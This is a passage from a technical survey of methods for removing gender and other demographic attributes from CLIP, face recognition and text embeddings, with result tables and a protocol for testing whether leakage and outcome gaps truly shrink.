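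Ordinary training lowers one loss step by step. Here, each network's step changes the other's loss, so training can overshoot again and again instead of settling. A toy model shows how. Let e be the difference between the average man and the average woman along one feature, and w the weight that the critic gives to this feature. The critic's advantage over guessing is roughly w × e, so the critic tries to raise this product and the predictor tries to lower it. If both take steps of size 0.5 at the same time, the values develop like this:

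| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender difference e | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.44 | −1.19 |
| Critic's weight w | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.5 | 1.28 |

The difference between men and women is almost gone after round 3, but the critic's weight is still large, so the predictor keeps changing in the same direction. By round 5, the difference has reversed and is larger than at the start. Smaller steps slow this down, and training the critic more before each change to the predictor also helps.

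The swap itself causes a problem because it trains the predictor to raise the critic's loss, which is very high when the critic is wrong about everyone. Anyone can then recover the gender by reversing the critic's answers. Alvi and colleagues avoided this in 2018 with a confusion loss, which measures how far the critic's answer is from giving every group the same probability. With two groups and a probability p for "man", it is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p). This is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.20 at both 0.9 and 0.1, so the predictor's loss is as high when the critic is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right.

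Their method worked best when the training data were badly skewed. When they trained on young women and older men, it raised gender accuracy on balanced test data from 70% to 86%, and with the ages reversed, from 62% to 82%. Removing age helped because it was a misleading cue to gender in these training data. But removing gender lowered their age classifier's accuracy from 78.9% to 78.1%, and removing gender, ancestral origin and head pose together lowered it from 79% to 74%.

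### Balanced data still gave biased predictions

Wang and colleagues, who defined dataset leakage and model leakage, used adversarial training on everyday scenes instead of faces. They trained one classifier to recognise objects in COCO and another to recognise actions in imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with verbs such as "cooking". They first tried a simpler remedy, which was to discard pictures until each label occurred about equally often with men and women. All values except the number of pictures are percentages or percentage points:

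| Training data | Pictures | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification | Task F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 22,826 | 67.72 | 70.46 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.15 | 63.22 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| imSitu, all | 24,301 | 68.26 | 76.93 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.99 | 74.83 | 21.63 | 33.94 |

After balancing, the true labels contained little information about gender, yet amplification stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues think the likely reason is that features without labels can't be balanced. Suppose equal numbers of men and women cook, but children often appear in the cooking pictures. A model may then treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women across the collection, the model will predict cooking too often for women.

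However, their measure may overstate the amplification. They computed dataset leakage from yes-or-no labels but model leakage from the model's numerical scores, which contain more information, and part of the difference could come from that. Balancing reduced model leakage on COCO by seven points, but it also left far fewer pictures to learn from, and F1 fell by almost eleven points.

Wang and colleagues then attached a critic to the network at one of three places. The first was the picture itself, where an extra network learned to mask parts of the image. The other two were the fourth and fifth blocks of convolutional layers, the fifth being the last before the classification. To reduce instability, they trained the classifier first, then the critic alone, and only then both against each other, with equal numbers of men and women in every batch. They compared this with simply hiding the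 people:

| Method | COCO amplification | COCO F1 | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.93 | 53.75 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Faces blacked out | 9.29 | 51.81 | 19.78 | 38.22 |
| Whole people blacked out, with a box around them | 5.29 | 41.81 | 10.08 | 22.75 |
| Critic on the picture | 8.02 | 52.82 | 15.49 | 36.88 |
| Critic on block 4 | 6.54 | 51.08 | 16.24 | 38.35 |
| Critic on block 5 | 4.57 | 52.54 | 6.63 | 37.85 |

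Block 5 was the best place for the critic on both datasets. Amplification fell by 54% on COCO and 68% on imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.21 and 2.26 points. This may be because a late layer has already discarded much of the picture's detail, which makes gender easier to separate from the task. Training the block 5 critic on balanced COCO data reduced amplification further, to 2.51, but F1 was only 38.98.

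Blacking out faces barely helped, and about half of the amplification remained even with the people hidden, so much of the gender information must come from clothing, posture and surroundings. This fits the masks that the network learned, some of which covered only the face and others the clothes or the whole person, while objects such as a frisbee usually stayed visible.

Wang and colleagues measured all these results with new classifiers trained after the removal. This is necessary because the information may remain even when the critic can only guess during training. Adversarial training doesn't always work this well, though, as Thong and Snoek's results on CelebA showed.

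### Adding a trained part to CLIP

Retraining CLIP takes a lot of compute, so most methods keep both encoders frozen and train a small addition. Berg and colleagues add learned embeddings to the beginning of each text query. They train these embeddings against a critic, and include CLIP's usual loss for matching pictures and text so that the queries keep their meaning.

DeAR, the method of Seth and colleagues, changes the image embeddings instead. It first trains a classifier to predict the attribute from CLIP embeddings. It then trains a second part, r, that adds a correction to each embedding:

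v′ = v + r(v)

*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) gives the loss for r as

λ₁ ‖v′ − v‖² + λ₂ × (the classifier's highest probability) − λ₃ × (the classifier's cross-entropy)

The first term keeps the new embedding close to the old one. The second makes the classifier unsure, and the third makes it wrong. The second term is meant to prevent swaps, but it does so only with suitable weights. For a picture of a man, an even guess gives a highest probability of 0.5 and a cross-entropy of 0.69. If the classifier instead assigns a probability of 0.9 to "woman", the values are 0.9 and 2.30. With λ₂ = λ₃ = 1, the last two terms add up to −0.19 for the even guess and −1.40 for the confident mistake, so training favors the mistake. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so only the first term can rule out an extreme swap. This is consistent with the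 criticism in the 2024 paper that DeAR is sensitive to its settings, though that paper proposes a competing method.

Because the classifier stays fixed while r learns, DeAR avoids the overshooting that occurs when two networks train against each other. But r learns to defeat only that classifier, and a new one may still be able to predict the attribute. The drop in gender skew mentioned earlier was small, and Seth and colleagues also report that ImageNet accuracy fell from 58.08% to 55.84%.

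In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that such losses occur because most methods edit only the image embeddings or only the text embeddings, so the two no longer match. Removing the same dimensions from both, as CLIP-clip does, isn't a reliable solution either, because the two have different biases. In their association test for gender and science, CLIP's text embeddings showed a large, significant negative effect, while its image embeddings showed a small positive effect that was not significant.

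Their own method trains one small network B to estimate the biased part of an embedding, whether it comes from a picture or a text. The system then subtracts that part, so v′ = v − B(v). Two losses train B:

- The alignment loss compares the biased part of a picture with many recent pictures, and the biased part of its caption with many recent captions. It is low when the two lists of similarities agree.
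- The counterfactual loss randomly replaces words such as "male" with "female" in the captions. After the subtraction, the caption should have the same similarities to pictures as the original caption had before, whichever word it now contains. B can only achieve this by removing what the word contributed.

The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16 after training on FairFace. "Prompt projection" is an older method that removes directions estimated from text prompts.

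| | Original | CLIP-clip | Prompt projection | Joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender MaxSkew, FairFace | 0.218 | 0.103 | 0.161 | 0.080 |
| Gender MaxSkew, FACET | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| ImageNet accuracy after removing gender | 68.31% | 68.00% | 65.07% | 68.05% |
| Age MaxSkew, FairFace | 0.657 | 0.647 | 0.777 | 0.608 |
| Age MaxSkew, FACET | 0.744 | 0.742 | 0.635 | 0.738 |

Gender skew fell by 63% on FairFace's cropped faces but by only 7% on FACET's whole scenes. Age skew fell by 7% on FairFace and by less than 1% on FACET. The method protects accuracy well, but it mostly improves fairness for gender and on pictures like those used in training. When Zhang and colleagues removed gender, age and race together, the age skew on FairFace hardly changed, at 0.649.

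Their claim that older methods damage CLIP is only partly convincing. It holds for prompt projection, but CLIP-clip lost just 0.31 points of ImageNet accuracy here, though it lost almost four with the smaller ViT-B/32. With the largest encoder they tested, CLIP-clip and joint removal reduced gender skew on FairFace about equally, from 0.193 to 0.139 and 0.138 respectively, but CLIP-clip lost more accuracy.

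The alignment loss also matters less for gender than the paper's argument suggests. Removing it raised gender skew on FairFace from 0.080 to 0.095, while removing the counterfactual loss raised it to 0.167. On FACET, removing the alignment loss slightly lowered gender skew, to 0.436. The alignment loss made a larger difference for race, where skew fell from 0.528 to 0.353 with both losses but only to 0.492 without alignment.

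### Switching off sparse features

The single numbers in an embedding rarely stand for anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. It has two parts, an encoder matrix E and a decoder matrix D:

z = ReLU(E(v − c₁))

v̂ = D z + c₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and c₁ and c₂ are learned constants. The list z contains the strength of each feature, and v̂ is the reconstructed embedding. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖v − v̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any one picture. For example, one picture's embedding might be reconstructed as 0.9 × "woman" + 0.5 × "glasses" + 0.3 × "outdoors". Setting the strength of "woman" to zero would leave only "glasses" and "outdoors".

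DebiasLens, the method of An and colleagues, applies this to CLIP. Its autoencoder has eight times as many features as the original embedding has numbers, and about 20 are active at a time. An and colleagues train it on FairFace without attribute labels, then use the labels to choose one feature typical of men and one typical of women by the rule described earlier.

The system sets both features to zero for every picture and reconstructs the embedding. Reconstruction also loses other information, so the final embedding is 60% reconstruction and 40% original. On ten easy ImageNet classes, accuracy was 99.5% with the original embeddings, 97.5% with the mixture and 59.1% with the reconstruction alone.

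The next table gives gender MaxSkew@1000, multiplied by 100, for several kinds of search on FairFace with CLIP ViT-B/16:

| What was edited | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Images, with DebiasLens | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Text, with DebiasLens | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| Both, with DebiasLens | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |
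| Text, with BendVLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |

Among the DebiasLens variants, editing the text worked better than editing the images, and editing both gave results in between. BendVLM, which fits its correction to each query, did best for occupations and activities. With a larger version of CLIP, the order of the DebiasLens variants changed. Editing the images reduced occupation skew from 31.5 to 20.4, while editing the text reduced it to 27.6. It is therefore hard to know in advance which to edit.

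As a control, An and colleagues switched off random features in the image encoder instead of the gender features. Gender skew was 14.1 with random features off and 13.9 with the gender features off, compared with 18.8 to 21.9 without any edit in their other tests. Nearly all of the improvement for images must therefore come from passing the embedding through the autoencoder. Switching off the age or race features, however, did reduce skew more than switching off random ones. With the pure reconstruction, age skew was 72.7 with the age features off and 90.1 with random features off, and the corresponding values for race were 43.5 and 57.6.

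DebiasLens can make search results more even, but gender remains easy to predict from the edited image embeddings. A classifier predicted it with 95.9% accuracy before the edit and 95.2% after.

The FairFace results may overstate how well DebiasLens works, because An and colleagues used them to choose the 60% mixture, which gave the lowest skew for text of all the mixtures they tried. PATA, another collection of pictures of people, is a fairer test because they didn't use it to make that choice. DebiasLens reduced occupation skew on PATA from 19.9 to 13.3, so the improvement isn't confined to FairFace.

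### Projecting out what the features detect

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, use the features only to find a bias direction, so they don't need the lossy reconstruction. Their method, Select-and-Project, has four steps:

1. Choose the 16 features whose strengths differ most between pictures of men and women.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict gender from these 16 strengths, as they are before the autoencoder sets low values to zero.
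3. Add up the features' encoder directions, which are the directions that each feature detects, using the regression weights.
4. Subtract each embedding's projection onto the resulting direction.

The last step subtracts one direction in the usual way, so only the estimate of b is new. The regression weights matter because features tend to combine gender with other things. Bărbălau and colleagues describe these features as "human + male" and "human + female". Removing both features also removes what they share, including information about hair, just as projecting out "male doctor" and "female doctor" removes "doctor". The regression gives one feature a positive weight and the other a negative weight, which cancels the shared part.

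They tested the method on CelebA, with hair colour as the task. KL divergence compares the gender mix of the first 500 search results with that of the whole collection, so zero is best. The last column gives the AUROC for the group with the worst result:

| Method | KL divergence | MaxSkew | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.114 | 0.294 | 0.755 |
| Subtracting the contribution of all 16 features | 0.061 | 0.263 | 0.528 |
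| Projecting out the 16 directions separately | 0.035 | 0.235 | 0.629 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.079 | 0.261 | 0.752 |

Select-and-Project was the only one of the three methods that preserved hair colour. Subtracting all the features made the search fairer, but the classifier could then hardly recognise hair colour.

The advantage of Select-and-Project over the usual way of switching off features is that it does less damage. With the same features, as in the table, the usual way had the lower KL divergence. Bărbălau and colleagues emphasise that their KL divergence is 3.2 times lower than the 0.260 they got with the usual way, but that figure came from switching off a different set of features, chosen with a linear probe, which made the search more biased than it was originally.

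For comparison, they also subtracted the weight direction of a linear probe trained directly on the embeddings, which raised KL divergence from 0.114 to 0.146. They argue that limiting the direction to 16 chosen features keeps it from using accidental correlations. That is plausible, but a probe's weights are a poor direction to remove anyway, and a difference of means would have been a stronger baseline.

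Because the method edits pictures, it can be combined with one that edits queries. Adding it to BendVLM reduced KL divergence from 0.019 to 0.010 on CelebA and from 0.010 to 0.008 on FairFace, although the error ranges overlap in both cases. The main practical drawback is that every encoder needs its own autoencoder, which the study trained on about 37 million pictures. The regression step also works only for attributes with two values.

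### Information leaks through readable concepts

Concept bottleneck models are meant to make the whole decision readable. They score each picture by its similarity to each concept in a list, such as "kettle", "piano" or "beach", and a linear classifier uses only these scores. If none of the concepts refers to gender, one might expect the scores to contain little information about it.

Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tested this on 200 actions from imSitu. A language model suggested the concepts and CLIP computed the scores. They compared the result with an ordinary classifier trained on CLIP embeddings and with CLIP choosing an action without any further training:

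| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.74% | 7.12% |
| Ordinary classifier | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19% |

The concepts reduced amplification by only half a point, because the scores are precise numbers and many of them together can contain far more information than the concepts' names suggest. Each score is the dot product of the picture's embedding with a concept's text embedding. If the text embeddings span the 512-dimensional space, which requires at least 512 concepts, the scores completely determine the picture's embedding, including its gender information.

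For one picture of someone frying food, the largest contributions to the model's prediction came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". But 332 concepts contributed, and the 307 weakest together counted about as much as the strongest eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking", so a person who read only the main concepts would have misunderstood why the model was right.

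Removing concepts that seemed related to gender didn't work well. A classifier retrained after the removal learned to get the same information from other concepts, so the concepts had to be removed after training. Keeping only the strongest concepts for each picture and rounding their scores worked better. This method requires no gender labels and can reduce several biases at once. Adding a critic during training improved the results further, and bias fell by 28% with very little loss of accuracy.

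### Using the labels without erasing the attribute

Erasing gender or ethnicity can hurt face recognition because both help to tell people apart. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, August 2026) proposed using demographic labels only to choose which faces the network compares during training.

A false match usually involves two people who look alike, and they often belong to the same demographic group. If a network separates people less well within one group, that group has more false matches. The method therefore adds a loss that compares each face a with other photographs of the same person and with photographs of strangers from the same group:

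L(a) = − average over p of ln [exp(s cos(a, p)) / sum over x of exp(s cos(a, x))]

Here p runs over the photographs of the same person, x runs over those and the photographs of strangers, and s is a constant. The exponential makes similar strangers count much more. With s = 10, a stranger with a cosine of 0.6 gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of one with 0.2. One version of the method uses only the ten most similar strangers and adds this loss to that of ArcFace. If the groups differ in size, it gives more weight to photographs from small groups. With four groups, for example, photographs from a group that makes up 10% of the total get a weight of 1 / (4 × 0.10) = 2.5.

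Linghu and colleagues report that their method produced smaller differences in error rates between ethnic groups than balanced training data alone, with competitive accuracy. The version with the ten most similar strangers was the most robust when the data were unbalanced. They didn't test whether the method reduces gaps between men and women or between age groups. It is meant for fairness and doesn't protect privacy, since it hides nothing from someone who steals the embeddings. It also requires training a face recognition network, so someone who has only a finished encoder can't use it.

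### Comparing the approaches

The results in this table come from different tests, so they give an idea of each approach's effect but can't rank them:

| Approach | Attribute labels | What needs training | Example of the effect | Can people inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic during training | For the training pictures | The encoder and a critic | COCO amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 | Only if it masks the picture |
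| Joint removal for frozen CLIP | For the training pictures | A small added network | Gender skew from 0.218 to 0.080 on faces, 0.478 to 0.446 on scenes | Hardly |
| Switching off sparse features | To choose the features | An autoencoder for each encoder | Occupation skew from 33.5 to 16.2 with edited text | Partly, through each feature's top images |
| Select-and-Project | To choose and weight the features | An autoencoder for each encoder | KL divergence from 0.114 to 0.079 | Partly, through the 16 features |
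| Concept bottleneck | None for the filter, training pictures for the critic | A linear classifier | 28% less amplification with filter and critic | Mostly, apart from many weak concepts |
| Comparing faces within groups | For the training pictures | The whole encoder | Smaller gaps in error rates between ethnic groups | Hardly |

A critic makes the most sense for someone who is already training an encoder or classifier and has attribute labels for the pictures. Of these approaches, only concept filtering works without those labels, though checking the result still requires some.

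The case for a trained method is weaker when the encoder is frozen. Zhang, An, Bărbălau and their colleagues did not compare their methods with Mean Projection or LEACE, which need labelled embeddings but no trained network. It is reasonable to try one of those first and use a trained method only if the outcome gap remains too large.

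## Checking that the attribute is gone and that results are fairer

A removal method can look successful just because its developers tested it with the same classifier or direction they used to remove the attribute. A different classifier may still detect the attribute in the edited embeddings. Even if none does, the system may still make more errors on women than on men, so remaining attribute information and outcome gaps need separate tests.

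### A test protocol

1. Choose the method's settings on validation pictures, then freeze the method.
2. Edit the labelled embeddings exactly as the finished system would, including any rescaling to length 1.
3. Train new probes on the edited embeddings. At least one should be linear, one a neural network and one based on nearest neighbours.
4. Test the probes on people who are new to both the probes and the method. Include a second dataset, and also train some probes on that dataset.
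5. Report the balanced accuracy of the strongest probe.
6. Measure how well the edited embeddings do their task, with error rates for each group.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with controls that use no attribute labels, such as keeping a random selection of the embedding's numbers.

The strongest probe counts because success proves more than failure. Öztürk and colleagues express this as a lower bound:

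I(C; R) ≥ H(C) − L

The information that the embedding R contains about the attribute C, written I(C; R), is at least H(C) − L, where H(C) is the uncertainty about the attribute without the embedding and L is the probe's average log loss on new people. With equal numbers of men and women, H(C) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so a probe with a loss of 0.50 shows that the embedding contains at least 0.19 nats of information about gender. A probe that gives each gender a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, which makes the bound zero. That bound holds for any embedding, so it doesn't show that the gender information is gone.

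The highest of several noisy probe scores tends to be slightly above chance even when the embeddings contain no gender information. To measure this effect, Öztürk and colleagues shuffled the gender labels between people 1,000 times. The 97.5th percentile of the strongest probe's score was between 50.0% and 51.4%, depending on the embeddings. They therefore call a gender leakage of up to 52.5% "near chance".

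Testing on new people matters just as much. In one experiment, a neural network had 88.7% accuracy on the people it was trained on but only 51.7% balanced accuracy on new people, because it had mostly memorised individuals.

A badly trained probe can also miss an attribute that is easy to find. Some methods squeeze all embeddings into a small region, and a network trained on such embeddings without any adjustment labelled every face male, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. Another network reached 70.4% on the same embeddings after the researchers rescaled each embedding dimension to a standard spread and gave both genders equal weight.

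### Ten earlier methods under the same test

Öztürk and colleagues applied a protocol of this kind to ArcFace embeddings of 512 numbers, comparing their own method, TEMPER, with ten earlier ones. They used the same 3.1 million pictures of 8,631 people to train their probes, which they call attackers, and every method that needs training. They measured gender leakage on 3,527 other people from IJB-C, a separate face dataset.

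There were four families of attacker:

- logistic regression, which is linear;
- a neural network with four hidden layers;
- a vote among the 1, 11 or 51 nearest embeddings with known gender;
- a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries.

The neural network was the strongest attacker on 127 of the 196 tested versions of the earlier methods. On the other 69, using it alone would have understated the leakage.

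TEMPER multiplies each embedding by a matrix that shortens it to k numbers. The matrix starts out as the one that keeps the k main principal components. Training then adjusts it against a gender classifier, aiming to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. The easiest way to do that would be to give everyone the same embedding, so a second loss penalises changes in the similarity between two photographs of one person:

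L_rel = average of (r · r′ − x · x′)² over pairs of photographs of the same person

Here x and x′ are the original embeddings and r and r′ are the shortened ones, all of length 1. If two photographs had a similarity of 0.7, giving everyone the same embedding would raise it to 1, for a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. In one comparison, the system accepted 84.0% of matching pairs with this loss, up from 70.9% without it. TEMPER also trains a network to reconstruct the original embedding, but that made little difference.

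The next table gives the true match rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts. The threshold is set so that the system accepts 1 in 1,000 pairs showing different people. Without removal, the true match rate was 97.6% and gender leakage was 96.0%. Each column gives a method's best result within a leakage limit, and "none" means no tested version met the limit.

| Method | How it works | Leakage up to 52.5% | Leakage up to 60% |
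|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Makes the group averages equal | none | none |
| INLP | Removes one probe's directions after another | none | none |
| SensitiveNets | Trains linear layers against a gender detector | none | none |
| PASS | Trains a layer against several critics | none | none |
| PFRNet | Separates identity from the attribute with an autoencoder | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVPF | Compresses the embedding and adds noise | 8.2% | 32.7% |
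| IVE | Deletes the numbers that best predict the attribute | none | 79.3% |
| Multi-IVE | Does the same with principal components | 15.7% | 68.8% |
| PE-MIU | Shuffles blocks of the embedding | 64.7% | 87.9% |
| FaRM | Trains a network to spread out each group's embeddings | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| TEMPER | Shortens the embedding and trains against a classifier | 82.4% | 94.2% |
| Control: principal components | Keeps the main components | 5.1% | 82.3% |
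| Control: random numbers | Keeps a random selection | 4.0% | 69.1% |

LEACE's theorem guarantees protection only against linear probes, and LEACE did not stop the neural network attacker. The linear attacker's balanced accuracy fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but the neural network's was 96.0%, compared with 95.8% before removal. Twenty rounds of INLP also stopped the linear attacker, whose accuracy was 49.5%, but the strongest attacker still reached 95.8%.

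Linear probes can mislead even before an attribute is removed. The linear attacker predicted gender with 88.3% balanced accuracy on embeddings from a larger face recognition network, compared with 65.1% on those from the smaller one. The neural network attacker reached about 96% on both. Someone using only a linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the smaller network's embeddings contained much less information about gender.

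### What the label-free controls add

The controls did surprisingly well without using gender labels. Keeping the 22 main principal components lowered leakage from 96.0% to 58.4% with a true match rate of 82.3%. At the 60% limit, this beat all ten earlier methods except PE-MIU. A shorter embedding can hold less information about gender or anything else, so a method that also shortens embeddings has to beat a control to show that its use of gender labels helps.

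The labels clearly helped when leakage was held closer to chance. With leakage limited to 52.5% and a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, TEMPER accepted 82.4% of matching pairs, compared with 76.7% for FaRM, the best earlier method, and only 5.1% for the better control. Resampling the test people gave a 95% interval of 4.8 to 6.5 points for the 5.7-point difference between TEMPER and FaRM. At the stricter false match rate of 1 in 10,000, TEMPER accepted 71.0% and FaRM 64.2%.

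The table slightly favours TEMPER because Öztürk and colleagues chose each method's best version by its test results. This helps methods with many versions, and TEMPER had the most. Comparing embeddings of equal length avoids this problem. With 42 numbers per embedding, TEMPER and the principal-component control both had a true match rate of about 92%, but leakage was 54.5% for TEMPER and 70.7% for the control. This is good evidence that training with gender labels removes gender information that shortening alone does not. With 22 numbers, though, shortening accounted for about 38 of the 44 percentage points by which TEMPER reduced leakage.

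The price was high even for the best method. At near-chance leakage, TEMPER rejected 17.6% of matching pairs, compared with 2.4% without removal.

### Low leakage that did not hold up

In one variant of TEMPER, the classifier used in training never got above 51.8% balanced accuracy across four settings, but a new neural network reached at least 62.2% on the same embeddings. The training classifier received a noisy copy of each embedding, while the system stored a version without noise. For example, if every man had the value 0.05 and every woman −0.05, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would limit the classifier to 52% accuracy. The stored values would have no noise, so rescaling them to length 1 would turn them into 1 and −1, which are easy to tell apart.

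Leakage can also fall because the embeddings have become useless. With DVPF at its strongest setting, gender leakage was 50.5%, but pairs of photographs had an average similarity of 0.995 whether they showed the same person or different people. Before the removal, the averages for same-person and different-person pairs differed by 0.741. A leakage score therefore means little without a task score from the same embeddings.

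PE-MIU shuffles the blocks of an embedding but removes nothing from it. With blocks of 32 numbers, the standard neural network predicted gender with 69.6% balanced accuracy, but an attacker that first worked out the original order of the blocks reached 91.1%. Standard probes aren't enough to test a method that hides information, because a real attacker would adapt to the method.

Using a second dataset can make a test too easy to pass as well as too hard. The researchers repeated the study with four ethnic groups, so chance was 25%. They trained attackers on one dataset and tested them on another, RFW. For a version of TEMPER with 128 numbers, the strongest attacker reached 36.2%. When the researchers instead trained attackers on half of the people in RFW and tested them on the other half, leakage rose to 53.4%. None of the ethnicity versions they tested this way stayed near chance, but the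 gender version with 22 numbers did, at 51.7%.

### What remains in the neighbours

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg recovered the gender bias of words from embeddings whose gender direction had been subtracted. They found the same problem with GN-GloVe, which instead trains word embeddings to hold most gender information in the last number, so that the user can delete it. After the deletion, a nonlinear classifier could still predict a word's original bias with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for ordinary embeddings.

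They also proposed a measure of bias that doesn't need the gender direction after it has been removed. For each word, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had originally been male-biased. The correlation between this count and the word's own original bias was 0.741 before the subtraction and still 0.686 afterwards.

These labels came from the words' original bias scores, not from people. Among the most male-biased words were "teammates" and "knee surgery", so the classifier may have partly detected sport rather than gender. In tests on images, labels based on how a person looks avoid this circularity.

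Gender can still be predicted from face embeddings after LEACE. In the study by Öztürk and colleagues, a vote among the 51 nearest faces predicted gender with 95.5% balanced accuracy before LEACE and 95.4% after it. LEACE made the average embeddings of men and women identical, but almost everyone's nearest neighbours were still mostly of their own gender.

### Protected templates can still reveal gender

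Some systems alter a face picture on the user's own device, so that a server can recognise the person without seeing the face. The altered version, called a template, may look like noise to a human. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *FaceLinkGen*, tested what a trained model could still learn from the templates of three such systems:

| | Protected templates | Original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, accuracy | 89.4% to 93.5% | 94.3% |
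| Race in seven groups, accuracy | 62.2% to 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Age, average error | 4.9 to 5.7 years | 4.4 years |

Very little had been lost. These systems are designed to hide a person's appearance while keeping their identity, not specifically to remove gender, so this doesn't directly test attribute removal. But it shows that an unreadable template is weak evidence that an attribute is gone.

Guo and colleagues also found that two of the systems had seemed safe in earlier tests because the networks used to reconstruct the faces had been poorly trained. With a better training procedure, the same general kind of network succeeded almost every time. The third system resisted that network but not a different type of attack. A failed attack is therefore worth reporting only if the attacker's model had enough data and training. The researchers suggest secret keys or encryption as stronger defences,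 since neither depends on the attacker's model being weak.

### Why lower leakage need not shrink outcome gaps

TEMPER narrowed the gap between men and women for one kind of error but not the other. The table shows error rates on IJB-C using the same threshold for everyone, which gives about 1 false match per 1,000 comparisons overall. Here, TEMPER used 62 numbers and had 57.0% leakage, while the control used 22 and had 58.4%.

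| | False matches per 1,000, women | False matches per 1,000, men | False non-matches, women | False non-matches, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| TEMPER | 0.97 | 0.89 | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| Principal components | 0.94 | 0.90 | 21.2% | 16.3% |

The false match rates became almost equal. But the gap in false non-matches grew from 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, so a woman who uses the system to unlock a door is worse off than before, both in absolute terms and compared with a man. (The ratio between the two rates did fall slightly, from 1.9 to 1.7.)

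The control made the false match rates just as equal without using any gender labels. This is partly because some false matches moved from same-gender pairs to mixed pairs. The rates for women and men count only comparisons within each gender. Before the removal, both were above the overall rate of about 1 per 1,000, so false matches between a man and a woman must have been rare. Afterwards, all these rates were close to 1 per 1,000, so the system confused men with women about as often as it confused people of the same gender.

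The improvement did not appear on the second dataset, RFW, either. At a false match rate of 1 in 100, women's rate was about 10% below men's before the removal and 19% below afterwards.

Text classification provides even clearer evidence that leakage and outcome gaps can change independently. Saillenfest and Lemberger removed gender from embeddings of short biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict each person's occupation. They compared their method, LEOPARD, with FaRM and a related method, KRaM. One version of LEOPARD applies LEACE first. The outcome gap is the equal opportunity difference, combined over 28 occupations.

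| Method | Gender probe's accuracy | Gap | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 0.156 | 79.5% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 0.073 | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 0.065 | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions kept | 58.8% | 0.066 | 53.4% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 0.082 | 54.1% |

Always guessing the larger gender would give 53.5% accuracy. The last method came closest to that figure but had the largest gap of the four. All four methods lowered the gap by about half or more, but they also reduced the classifier's accuracy by roughly a third.

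Even the 54.1% is probably too optimistic. With that method, the differences between the shares of men and women assigned to each occupation still added up to 0.29 over all occupations. Guessing gender from the predicted occupation alone would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5 + 0.29/4, or 57%. The system's own output can reveal an attribute that a probe has missed, so an attacker that uses this output is worth including in the tests.

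Perfect removal wouldn't guarantee equal errors either. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are surgeons. If the embeddings contain nothing about gender, a classifier has to label the same share of men and women as surgeons, which makes the demographic parity difference zero. When the true shares differ, as they do here, it must misclassify some people. Suppose it labels 35 of each as surgeons. At best, it finds all 20 female surgeons but only 35 of the 50 male ones, so the equal opportunity difference is 0.70 − 1.00 = −0.30. It could label 50 of each and find every surgeon, but then it would also wrongly label 30 women as surgeons.

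Leakage can also fall with little effect on outcomes, as in the comparison of SFID and SPD on FACET. This may be because the classifier never used the information that the stronger method removed.

### Evidence for a fairness claim and for a privacy claim

The main evidence for a fairness claim is the finished system's error rates for each group, measured on pictures like those it will process. The tester should report both false matches and false non-matches, because groups with the same false match rate can still have different false non-match rates. If another classifier uses the embeddings, the tester has to retrain it before measuring its errors, because retraining can bring back much of the gap, as it did after LEACE. The comparison also needs error bars and a label-free control with a similar loss of accuracy. A leakage score can help explain the error rates but can't replace them.

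Evidence for a privacy claim must come from leakage, not from equal error rates, and the claim should name the attackers tested. For example, a test can support the claim that "four kinds of attacker, trained on another dataset, could not predict gender above 52.5%", but it cannot show that the embeddings contain no gender information. The attackers should include one designed to attack the method and one with labelled embeddings from the same collection. The claim must also exclude people whose labelled embeddings the attacker already has.

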